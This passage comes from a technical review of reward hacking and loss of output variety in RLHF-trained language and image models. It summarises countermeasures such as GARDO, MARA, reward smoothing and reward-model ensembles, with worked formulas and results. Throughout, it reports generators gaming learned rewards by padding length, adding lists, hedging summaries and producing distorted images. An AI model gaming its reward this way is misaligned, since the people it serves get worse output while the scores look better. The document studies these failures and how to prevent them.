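The 80% figure is weak evidence that ArtifactReward would work as well elsewhere. The same team built the test pairs and the remedy, and the paper doesn't report keeping the pictures used to tune the question separate from those used to test it. The WISE results are more convincing because a different model, GPT-4o, judged the images. But GPT-4o and ArtifactReward are both multimodal models judging realism, so they could miss the same defects, and no humans judged the images in the benchmark. ArtifactReward also becomes a proxy once a generator trains on it. It ranked the defective picture higher in 39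 of the 202 pairs, and longer training could steer a generator towards the kinds of defects it misses.

### Penalizing only suspicious pictures

The usual defense against reward hacking is a KL penalty, but it can also limit real improvement. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw a requested number of objects, from one to nine. The original model drew the right number 28% of the time. GRPO raised this to 77% without a penalty, but only to 41% with a KL weight of $\beta = 0.04$.

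Their method, GARDO, applies the penalty only to pictures whose reward looks suspicious. One round goes as follows.

1. The generator makes 24 pictures for each prompt. The proxy reward scores them, and so do the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, which are not part of the reward.
2. For each scorer, the software calculates what share of the batch each picture beats. A picture's uncertainty is its share on the proxy minus its average share on the other two. For example, a shop sign might beat 95% of the batch on legible text, 30% on aesthetics and 20% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25, or 0.70.
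3. The KL penalty applies only to the most uncertain pictures, initially 10% of them. This fraction rises or falls by a tenth when the average uncertainty moves outside its recent range.
4. When the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 updates at most, the current generator becomes the new reference model.

GARDO also gives more weight to good pictures that differ from others for the same prompt, to protect variety. The table shows results after 600 training steps with legible text as the reward. HPSv3 is a later version of HPS.

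| Training | Legible text | PickScore | HPSv3 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 0.83 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 0.61 |
| GRPO, every picture penalized | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 0.90 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 0.92 |

GARDO achieved nearly all of the gain in legible text without lowering the other scores. PickScore and HPSv3 are independent checks, but ImageReward is not, because GARDO uses it to help choose which pictures to penalize.

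Results were more mixed when the reward was a check of composition. GARDO and unpenalized GRPO both raised the composition score from 0.63 to 0.95, but HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 9.27 with GARDO and to 6.73 with unpenalized GRPO. Penalizing every picture raised HPSv3 to 10.17, but the composition score reached only 0.81. GARDO therefore offers a better compromise than either alternative, although it did not entirely prevent the fall in HPSv3 on this task.

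Steps 2 and 4 also have a potential weakness. The uncertainty measure compares pictures only within a batch, so it would not change if every picture became equally blurred, and the moving reference model puts no fixed limit on total drift. The experiments showed no such collapse. After 1,400 training steps on legible text, the HPSv3 score was 9.51, only slightly below its starting value. But the evaluation relied on automatic scores, and a much longer run would be a harder test.

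### Smoothing the reward model

To keep gradient methods such as DRaFT from exploiting sharp peaks in the reward, Kim and Sim developed reward sharpness-aware fine-tuning. It replaces a picture's score with the lowest score among pictures within a small distance $\rho$:

$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} r(x + \delta) \approx r(x) - \rho\,\|\nabla r(x)\|$$

The approximation holds because moving a distance $\rho$ directly against the gradient lowers the score by about $\rho$ times the gradient's length. Suppose the worst small change would lower one picture's score from 3.0 to 1.0 and another's from 2.5 to 2.3. Ordinary training favors the first picture, but training on the smoothed reward favors the second.

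Each update also accounts for small changes to the generator's weights. The software first calculates the gradient with respect to these weights and temporarily shifts them in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. It then generates an image with the shifted weights, adds the small change to the image that lowers the reward most, and calculates the training gradient there. It applies this gradient to the original weights. The reward model needs no retraining, but each update takes extra computation.

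Kim and Sim used HPSv2 as the reward and tested four gradient methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. One of them, AlignProp, resembles DRaFT but passes the gradient back through a random number of steps. On the HPSv2 test prompts, AlignProp raised HPS from 23.57 to 24.93 while PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21, which suggests mild reward hacking. Adding smoothing to AlignProp raised HPS to 32.02 and PickScore to 21.53. For DRaFT, smoothing raised HPS from 26.87 to 28.28 and PickScore from 20.67 to 20.91. Gains on larger generators were mostly smaller. With Stable Diffusion 3, PickScore after smoothing was within about 0.2 points of the original model's.

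The jump in HPS is surprising for a method meant to stop a generator from exploiting HPS. It suggests that smoothing also makes training more effective, perhaps because AlignProp's usual settings worked badly here. Comparing pictures made with and without smoothing at the same HPS score would show more clearly how much hacking smoothing prevents. The paper also reports inconsistent ImageReward scores for DRTune, another of the four methods. With smoothing, the main results table gives 1.452, but the text and a second table give 0.903. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 human evaluators but consider it too small for definite conclusions.

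### Why people notice what the scores miss

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys many more failures, including grid patterns, lopsided faces, motionless video clips and huge lettering added to satisfy a check for text. Most people would notice these at a glance, partly because they judge more than one aspect of a picture, unlike a check for legible text.

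Preference scorers reduce a whole picture to one number, and Wang and colleagues point out that such global scores often fail to penalize local distortions. An extra hand may cover 1% of a picture, while stronger colors affect all of it. Real reward models are not simple averages, but suppose a score were the average quality of 100 equal regions, each rated from 0 to 1. Ruining one region would lower the score by at most 0.01, and colors that raised every other region by 0.02 would more than make up for it. One extra hand can spoil a portrait for people, so they are much less willing to make this trade.

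A related problem occurs in 3D generation, where a generator may put a face on every side of a head. Researchers call this the Janus problem, after the two-faced Roman god. A scorer that rates each flat view separately can give them all high scores, even though a person who turns the head around sees the mistake immediately.

The training comparisons may also contain too little information about defects. If most pairs differ mainly in style or in how well they match the prompt, a reward model can learn little from the labels about how much an extra hand should count. ImageReward's annotators rated fidelity separately before ranking the pictures, which may help explain why it did best among the existing scorers on Hong and colleagues' pairs. ArtifactReward did better still by asking a general-purpose model about defects directly, so current models can detect at least some of them. The malformed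 pictures therefore mostly reflect errors by the reward model. They do not fool the people whose preferences it is supposed to predict, whereas a persuasive argument for a wrong answer can.

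## Loss of variety in the outputs, 2022 to 2026

A generator's answers to the same request can all be good and still be nearly identical. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five separate requests for a joke about coffee. All five get the same reply, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged.

Researchers have blamed this mode collapse on the training objective, the preference data, and the training before reinforcement learning. There is some evidence for each.

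### Measuring variety

Variety among the answers to one prompt is different from variety across prompts. A generator that has a different poem for each subject, but always repeats that poem when given the same subject, has plenty of variety across prompts and none within a prompt. If every poem also ends with a sunrise, the generator has lost some of its variety across prompts too. Answers can also vary in wording but not in meaning, as when sixteen answers to a question about insomnia all use different words to recommend putting the phone away.

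Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made an early controlled comparison that separated these kinds of variety. They drew 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. If $O_i$ is the set of outputs for prompt $i$ and $D$ is a measure of how varied a set of texts is, then

$$\text{per-prompt variety} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across-prompt variety} = D\big(\{\text{one output from each } O_i\}\big)$$

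They used three versions of $D$. For wording, they counted distinct runs of one to five words and corrected for length. For meaning, they converted each text to an embedding and subtracted the average similarity between embeddings from 1. For the third version, they used a classifier to judge whether sentences from different outputs contradicted or implied one another, and treated more contradictions as more variety.

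The team trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, using data from Stiennon and colleagues and PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05. After reinforcement learning, the summaries of any one post varied much less in wording and meaning than those of the supervised model. Variety across summaries of different posts fell much less. The contradiction measure showed no meaningful difference in either case. OPT models of several sizes gave similar results.

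Choosing the best of 16 supervised summaries with the same reward model did not reduce variety across posts. Kirk and colleagues concluded that using a reward model cannot fully explain the drop. But best-of-16 moves the output distribution by at most 1.8 nats, and PPO probably moved it much further, so the comparison doesn't show which method narrows the outputs more for the same amount of optimization.

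A stronger KL penalty lowered both the quality of the summaries and their variety on each prompt, even though it should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point. Nobody has explained why. In initial tests on general instructions, the team found no meaningful loss of variety, but they suspected that their measures work poorly on long answers. The study is therefore good evidence about short summaries but much weaker evidence about chatbots.

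### A concentrated optimum

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that perfect training would often remove variety, because the best solution to the usual objective has little of it. For two responses to the same prompt, the KL-penalized optimum satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

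Suppose the reference model gives two jokes equally often, and one scores 0.1 higher, a difference that could easily be noise in the reward model. At $\beta = 0.05$, the higher-scoring joke becomes $e^{2}$, or 7.4, times as likely as the other, so it gets 88% of their combined probability. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the ratio is $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$.

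Suppose the two jokes score the same, but the reference model is three times as likely to produce one as the other. The reward term is zero, so the optimum keeps this 3 to 1 ratio whatever the value of $\beta$. This case is common with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer earns 1. Weakening the penalty does not make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

If the rarer joke scores 0.1 higher, the two are equally likely at $\beta = 0.1/\log 3$, or 0.091. The common joke is more likely above that value, and the rarer one is more likely below it. At $\beta = 0.05$, the rarer joke has 71% of their combined probability. Other pairs of jokes will generally be equally likely at other values of $\beta$, so no single value can make a large set of good answers equally likely.

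Some researchers have tried reversing the KL penalty, because minimizing $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ is reputed to make a model cover every kind of output. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this reputation comes from fitting simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, to data with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to fit both peaks with either direction of the penalty. With the reversed penalty, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Two equally rewarded jokes have the same denominator, so the optimum keeps the reference model's 3 to 1 preference between them.

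*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum and states that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows only that every response the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. That probability can still be too small for the response to ever appear in practice, as with a joke whose probability is $10^{-43}$.

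### Rewarding rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards in each batch so that the optimum makes all good answers equally likely.

1. It treats every response with a reward of at least $\tau$ as good.
2. Among the good responses, it picks the one most likely under the reference model as the anchor, $z$.
3. It replaces the reward of each good response $y$ with $r(z) + \beta \log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$. Other rewards stay the same.

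Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers 60% and 20% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time, with $\beta = 0.05$. The common correct answer is the anchor, and its reward stays at 1. The reward for the rarer one rises to $1 + 0.05\log 3$, or about 1.055. This increase exactly cancels the 3 to 1 ratio between their reference probabilities, so the optimal policy gives each correct answer a probability of almost 50%.

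The team first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output 1 or 2 at random, giving a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With ordinary rewards, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the original model already favored. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

The theory explains only part of this result. If the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the original preference for 1 without increasing it, and doesn't explain why any run would settle on 2. The updates themselves probably contributed, because a number that happens to come up more often in the early batches receives more reinforcement, and a weak KL penalty does little to reverse that.

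A test with a learned reward is more relevant to ordinary chatbots. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat prompts, with rewards from a 4-billion-parameter reward model. MARA modified the rewards in a version of RLOO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt. The usual form of the KL penalty is called "reverse" KL.

| Training | Training reward | Separate reward model | Wording | Meaning | Distinct answers |
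|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA increased variety of wording and scored better on the reward model not used in training. Variety of meaning, as measured by embeddings, stayed below the original model's. The count of distinct answers rose, but its standard errors are about 0.25, so the gain with the usual KL penalty could be chance. In drug design, MARA found a slightly larger number of unique high-scoring molecules (6,834 against 6,569 on one task), with about the same structural variety.

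MARA may also be vulnerable to errors in learned rewards, because it gives the largest bonuses to high-scoring responses to which the reference model assigns the lowest probability, and a reward model is more likely to score unfamiliar responses incorrectly. The better scores from the separate reward model suggest that this did little harm here, but it might do more in a longer run.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty can counteract but not remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the final probabilities are proportional to the rewards. Two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would get probabilities of 53% and 47%. For open-ended text, countless poor responses with small positive rewards might together take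 most of the probability.

### A taste for familiar text

In the 3 to 1 example, the two jokes had equal rewards. Zhang and colleagues argue that a learned reward would usually favor the more common one, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and model it as

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

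Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response, and the reference model's log-probability stands in for familiarity. (Their model also has a noise term that is the same for all responses to a prompt and has no effect on the optimum.) Putting this reward into the KL-penalized optimum gives

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}/\beta}$$

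since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, and a 3 to 1 preference between equally good jokes becomes 9 to 1. If $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, it becomes $3^6$, or 729 to 1. Because the bias is a human error, a more accurate reward model would not remove it.

To test for the bias, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that shared a prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and checked whether people rated the more probable response as more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's, both clearly above zero.

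These values can't go straight into the formula, because the team estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole response. If two 100-token responses differ by 0.1 nats per token, the estimate of $\alpha = 0.57$ implies a reward difference of 0.057. Their total log-probabilities differ by 10 nats, so the formula with the same $\alpha$ would give 5.7. For responses of this length, a comparable $\alpha$ is about 0.0057. At $\beta = 0.05$ the exponent is then 1.11, which raises a 3 to 1 ratio to only 3.4 to 1. At $\beta = 0.001$ the exponent is 6.7, so the bias could still matter a great deal when the penalty is weak.

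The HelpSteer result is consistent with a preference for familiar text, but part of the estimated bias may be a reasonable preference for clear writing. A clearly organized answer may be both more helpful and more probable than an equally correct but rambling one.

### Majority preferences

Differences of opinion among labelers can disappear in a similar way. If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward advantage of $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or $\log 4$. When the reference model gives both equally often, the optimum prefers A by a ratio of

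$$e^{(\log 4)/\beta} = 4^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, A gets 80% of the probability, matching the share of people who prefer it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A are $4^{10}$ to one, or about a million to one, and A gets 99.9999%. The calculation assumes that the rewards keep their Bradley-Terry scale. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use this example in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* to argue that RLHF and DPO greatly overrepresent majority views. They found that published values of $\beta$ usually lie between 0.01 and 0.1.

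Slocum and colleagues expect the same to happen to choices that hardly matter, such as which of two synonyms to use. If people prefer one synonym 52% of the time, the optimal model uses it 69% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.97% of the time at $\beta = 0.01$.

They blame the KL penalty, which seems odd when removing it would concentrate the optimum even more. Their complaint is that one coefficient controls two things. The KL penalty equals

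$$-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards spreading probability over many responses, while the cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ penalizes responses that the reference model finds unlikely. Because the two terms share a coefficient, a developer who wants more spread also has to accept a stronger pull towards the reference model. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own coefficient, $\alpha$. (This is unrelated to the $\alpha$ of typicality bias.) The new optimum is the usual optimum raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled to sum to one. With $\alpha = 2\beta$, a ratio of 99 to 1 between two responses becomes about 10 to 1.

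In one demonstration, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. It often reused the same doctor's name and family relationship. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes each token more random, added variety, but some stories broke down into fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning produced varied stories with much less damage.

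Representing everyone's preferences in proportion is not always desirable. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may have been error. If so, favoring the majority filters out mistakes. The researchers got the best results with a setting between ordinary DPO and full proportionality.

### Variety lost before reinforcement learning

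Kirk and colleagues used a supervised model as their baseline, so they could not measure how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. In 2024, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reported that the supervised and reward-based stages affect different kinds of variety. In April 2026, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras gave a more detailed account in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using the Olmo 3 models that the Allen Institute had released from every stage of training.

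The study tested 13 models with 7 billion parameters each on 15 tasks and drew 16 outputs per prompt. The Think models reason at length before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models were trained without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The table shows the average change in semantic variety at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
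|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large early loss of variety in Think to its training data, about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct data came from more sources. This fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that a supervised model still had plenty of variety, since their model had learned from summaries by many Reddit users.

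However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Instruct's supervised training started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety, and restored some of it, leaving a 38% loss. More varied data may have caused this recovery, but retraining alone could also have contributed. Nobody trained otherwise identical models on outputs from different numbers of teachers.

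The study also can't show how a learned reward model affects variety, because none of the 13 models was trained against a conventional one. Karouzos and colleagues describe the final stage as using verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, and Olmo 3's developers used a language model as a judge for general chat.

The 93% for RL-Zero is less impressive because these models had improved much less. They solved 50% to 61% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judging model preferred their creative writing to the base model's only about half the time. Reinforcement learning can also reduce variety sharply. The last stage of Instruct's training removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K.

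The outputs mostly lost variety in meaning. The effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from an average of about 3.4 to 1.8, while variety of wording stayed level or increased. When Think wrote stories, its wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 and its meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who checked only for repeated phrases would have concluded that training had made the stories more varied.

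### Whether the variety is still there

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell, by 18 percentage points on GSM8K, but variety hardly changed. They concluded that the loss of variety is built into the models' weights and that changing how the models are run is not enough to fix it.

That conclusion seems too broad for a test of one change. Zhang and colleagues recovered much of the variety in creative writing by asking a model for several responses with their probabilities, as in "Tell 5 jokes with their probabilities". They reported 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary prompts produced, and about 67% of the base model's variety. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to a prompt, and that the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list.

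Most of this method's benefit may come from asking for a list rather than from asking for probabilities, because a model writing a list can avoid repeating its earlier answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking for all the answers to simple questions that have many. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple request covered 92.8% of the possible answers, and the request with probabilities covered 87.2%. With the instructions in a separate system prompt, the figures were 76.3% and 77.6%. The benefit doesn't extend to requests for a single joke, which still produce the usual one.

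### When less variety is better

Some of the variety that training removes consists of mistakes. A model that gets half its mathematics problems wrong can be wrong in many ways, and that variety is not worth preserving. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety among all 16 outputs and again among only the correct ones. If variety falls among all the outputs but not among the correct ones, the lost variety consisted of mistakes.

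The share of the loss of variety that remained among correct answers depended on the task. It was less than 10% on HumanEval (a set of programming problems), 38% on another programming test, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 83% on the instruction-following test IFEval. Even on HumanEval, Think's correct programs were similar in structure.

Variety among correct answers can still be useful when a developer draws several attempts and takes the most common answer. RL-Zero's mathematics model and Think without its reasoning both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first try. Voting over 16 attempts added 15 percentage points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as varied, but only 7 for Think. Voting helps when attempts fail in different ways, but it made every model worse on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, because the most common answer was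 often the misconception.

In story writing, Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the base model's variety, but a judging model preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile is partly a matter of taste. It benefits a reader who wants one good story but may not benefit a magazine that asks for a hundred. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, Think lost 78% of its variety. Karouzos and colleagues' measures cannot show whether the lost answers expressed different opinions or only made the same point in different ways.

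### Images

In image generators, the loss is often visible in a few pictures made from the same prompt. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used DRaFT to train two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore or HPSv2. Given the prompt of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, the larger model produced six pictures with high PickScores but nearly the same pose and background, even though each started from different noise. Before this training, the same model's six pictures were all different.

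As with text, the image generator that maximizes reward without a penalty produces only the top-scoring picture for each prompt. Jena and colleagues prove this and conclude that reward hacking does not come from flaws in the reward. Their conclusion holds for the loss of variety, but they also count oversaturated textures as reward hacking, and the proof doesn't explain those. A reward model that gave such textures low scores would not lead training towards them.

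Measuring variety in pictures is awkward because standard measures compare the new pictures with the original model's. A generator that learned to turn every photograph into an oil painting would score badly even if it kept all the original poses and settings. Jena and colleagues proposed a measure that ignores such shifts. They convert the pictures into lists of features, find the directions in which each set of pictures varies most, and add up the squared differences between the two sets' variances along those directions:

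$$\sum_i (\lambda_i - \lambda_i')^2$$

A KL penalty preserved some variety, but its weight was hard to set. A weight of 10 worked well for the larger model, while the smaller one broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Trying each new weight took another 32 GPU-hours of training. The penalty also applied equally to every denoising step, although the team found that early steps determine the overall content of a picture and later ones add detail.

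Their alternative, Annealed Importance Guidance, needs no further training. It mixes the predictions of the original model, $f_{\text{base}}$, and the trained one, $f_\theta$, at each step:

$$\gamma(t)\, f_{\text{base}}(x_t, t) + \big(1 - \gamma(t)\big)\, f_\theta(x_t, t)$$

The weight $\gamma$ falls from 1 at the start of denoising to 0 at the end, so the original model sets the composition, which keeps the pictures varied, and the trained model finishes them in the style that the reward favors. On the team's automatic measures, this method balanced reward and variety better than the KL penalty did. In a study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants found its pictures more varied and of higher quality than those from DRaFT without a penalty. The study made no other comparison, so it doesn't show that people would prefer the method to DRaFT with a well-chosen penalty.

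Higher reward does not always mean less variety. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compared PPO with a variant called LOOP on an aesthetic reward, using prompts for a hippopotamus, an octopus, a snail and a cheetah. PPO produced the least varied pictures for all four. The strongest version of LOOP got the highest reward and kept variety high. PPO's loss of variety was evidently unnecessary, at least at the rewards these runs reached.

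*Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) points out that if variety is added to the reward, a generator can exploit the sum of the two. If one unit of variety counts as much as two units of reward, replacing a good picture with a bad one that looks unlike the rest can raise a batch's total.

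## Countermeasures and how well they work, 2023 to 2026

ArtifactReward and GARDO guard against particular faults in image rewards, and MARA guards against loss of variety. More general defenses for learned rewards combine several reward models, limit how far the generator can drift, collect new comparisons as it changes, or repair the reward model itself. A defense can stop known exploits and still miss new ones. It can also do well on a fixed set of examples but fail once a generator trains against it.

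### Scoring with several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them probably won't fool the rest. Such a group is called an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of one response: their mean $\bar r$, their minimum, and the mean less a penalty for disagreement,

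$$\bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Second | 4.5, 1.0, 1.2, 4.3, 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The second response has the higher mean, because two very high scores outweigh three low ones. The first has the higher minimum, and also the higher penalized mean for any $\lambda$ above about 0.15. But if the two high scores are the accurate ones, selecting by the minimum means rejecting the better response.

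Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale. Bradley-Terry training does not provide one, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt does not change the loss. If one model scored everything 5 points lower than the others, its score would always be the minimum and the other four models would have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. The penalty moves scores of 5 and 4, for example, towards 0.5 and −0.5.

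Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a setup similar to Gao and colleagues'. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 1.4-billion-parameter generator, and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Ensembles usually had five proxies, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

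With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies ended with gold scores up to about 30% higher than a single proxy's, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Overoptimization did not occur when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or by penalizing disagreement, but it did occur with the mean when the labels were noisy.

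Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the minimum score or the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to either rule prevented it without notably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores increased about 2.5-fold when the generator trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the disagreement penalty. The generator trained on the mean was evidently producing responses that some of the reward models scored too highly.

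The randomly flipped labels may make ensembles look better than they are, because random flips have no pattern for a generator to exploit. Real labelers make systematic mistakes, such as favoring longer answers, and all five models would learn those mistakes if trained on the same labels.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons made by people and found more reward hacking. They also varied how much the ensemble members differed. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five T5 models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task to get 25 reward models. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. But two models with different pretraining chose different responses from the same set of 16 more than half the time.

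Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best. With best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model rated the outputs above the supervised model's 85.3% of the time when a single 3-billion-parameter reward model was used, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately. Under PPO, the larger model's scores eventually fell in many runs with single reward models, and least often with the separately pretrained ensembles. However, the larger model had been trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles and might share their errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those comparisons, showed more cases in which further training made the outputs worse.

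Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific exploits that still worked against the ensemble. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained a list. After training against the ensemble, about half of the model's responses did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

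Averaging the reward models' scores may have contributed to the problem with lists. Training against three of the five individual reward models also raised the share of lists to about half, and the team tracked these exploits only for an ensemble that used the mean. Using the minimum score might have resisted lists better, but it could not have fixed the problem with length, because every model in the ensemble rewarded length.

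To see why, suppose five models reward each extra unit of length by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points. The minimum score then rises by 0.8 points per unit without limit. The disagreement penalty eventually stops the growth, because the variance of the scores rises with the square of the extra length. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalized score for $L$ extra units is $L - 0.01L^2$, which peaks at 50 units. If one unit is a standard deviation of length in the preference data, the response would be absurdly long by then. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near their training examples, but reinforcement learning can move the generator to outputs where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

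Pretraining five reward models takes a lot of compute, so others have looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one 1.3-billion-parameter network with three output layers, each giving its own score. Under PPO, with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this reduced overoptimization compared with a single score. But the three outputs share nearly all their parameters, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest they would also share most of their errors.

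### A stricter limit on drift

Another approach leaves the reward model's errors in place and limits how far the generator can exploit them. The KL penalty does this, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping the run early. It also barely penalizes some dangerous changes. In the earlier example based on Kwa and colleagues' proof, raising a response's probability from one in a trillion to one in 1,000 produces a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats.

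Laidlaw and colleagues propose the chi-squared divergence instead:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

KL divergence uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared divergence uses the square of the ratio itself, so it rises much more when a response becomes far more common. In the one-in-a-trillion example, the ratio is a billion and the chi-squared divergence is $10^{-12} \times (10^9)^2$, or about a million.

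Limiting chi-squared gives a guarantee if the proxy correlates with the gold reward on the reference model's outputs, as Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires. Measure both rewards from their averages on those outputs, in standard deviations, and call their correlation $\rho$. The proxy then equals $\rho$ times the gold reward plus an error $e$, which is uncorrelated with the gold reward and has variance $1 - \rho^2$. Training changes the average error by

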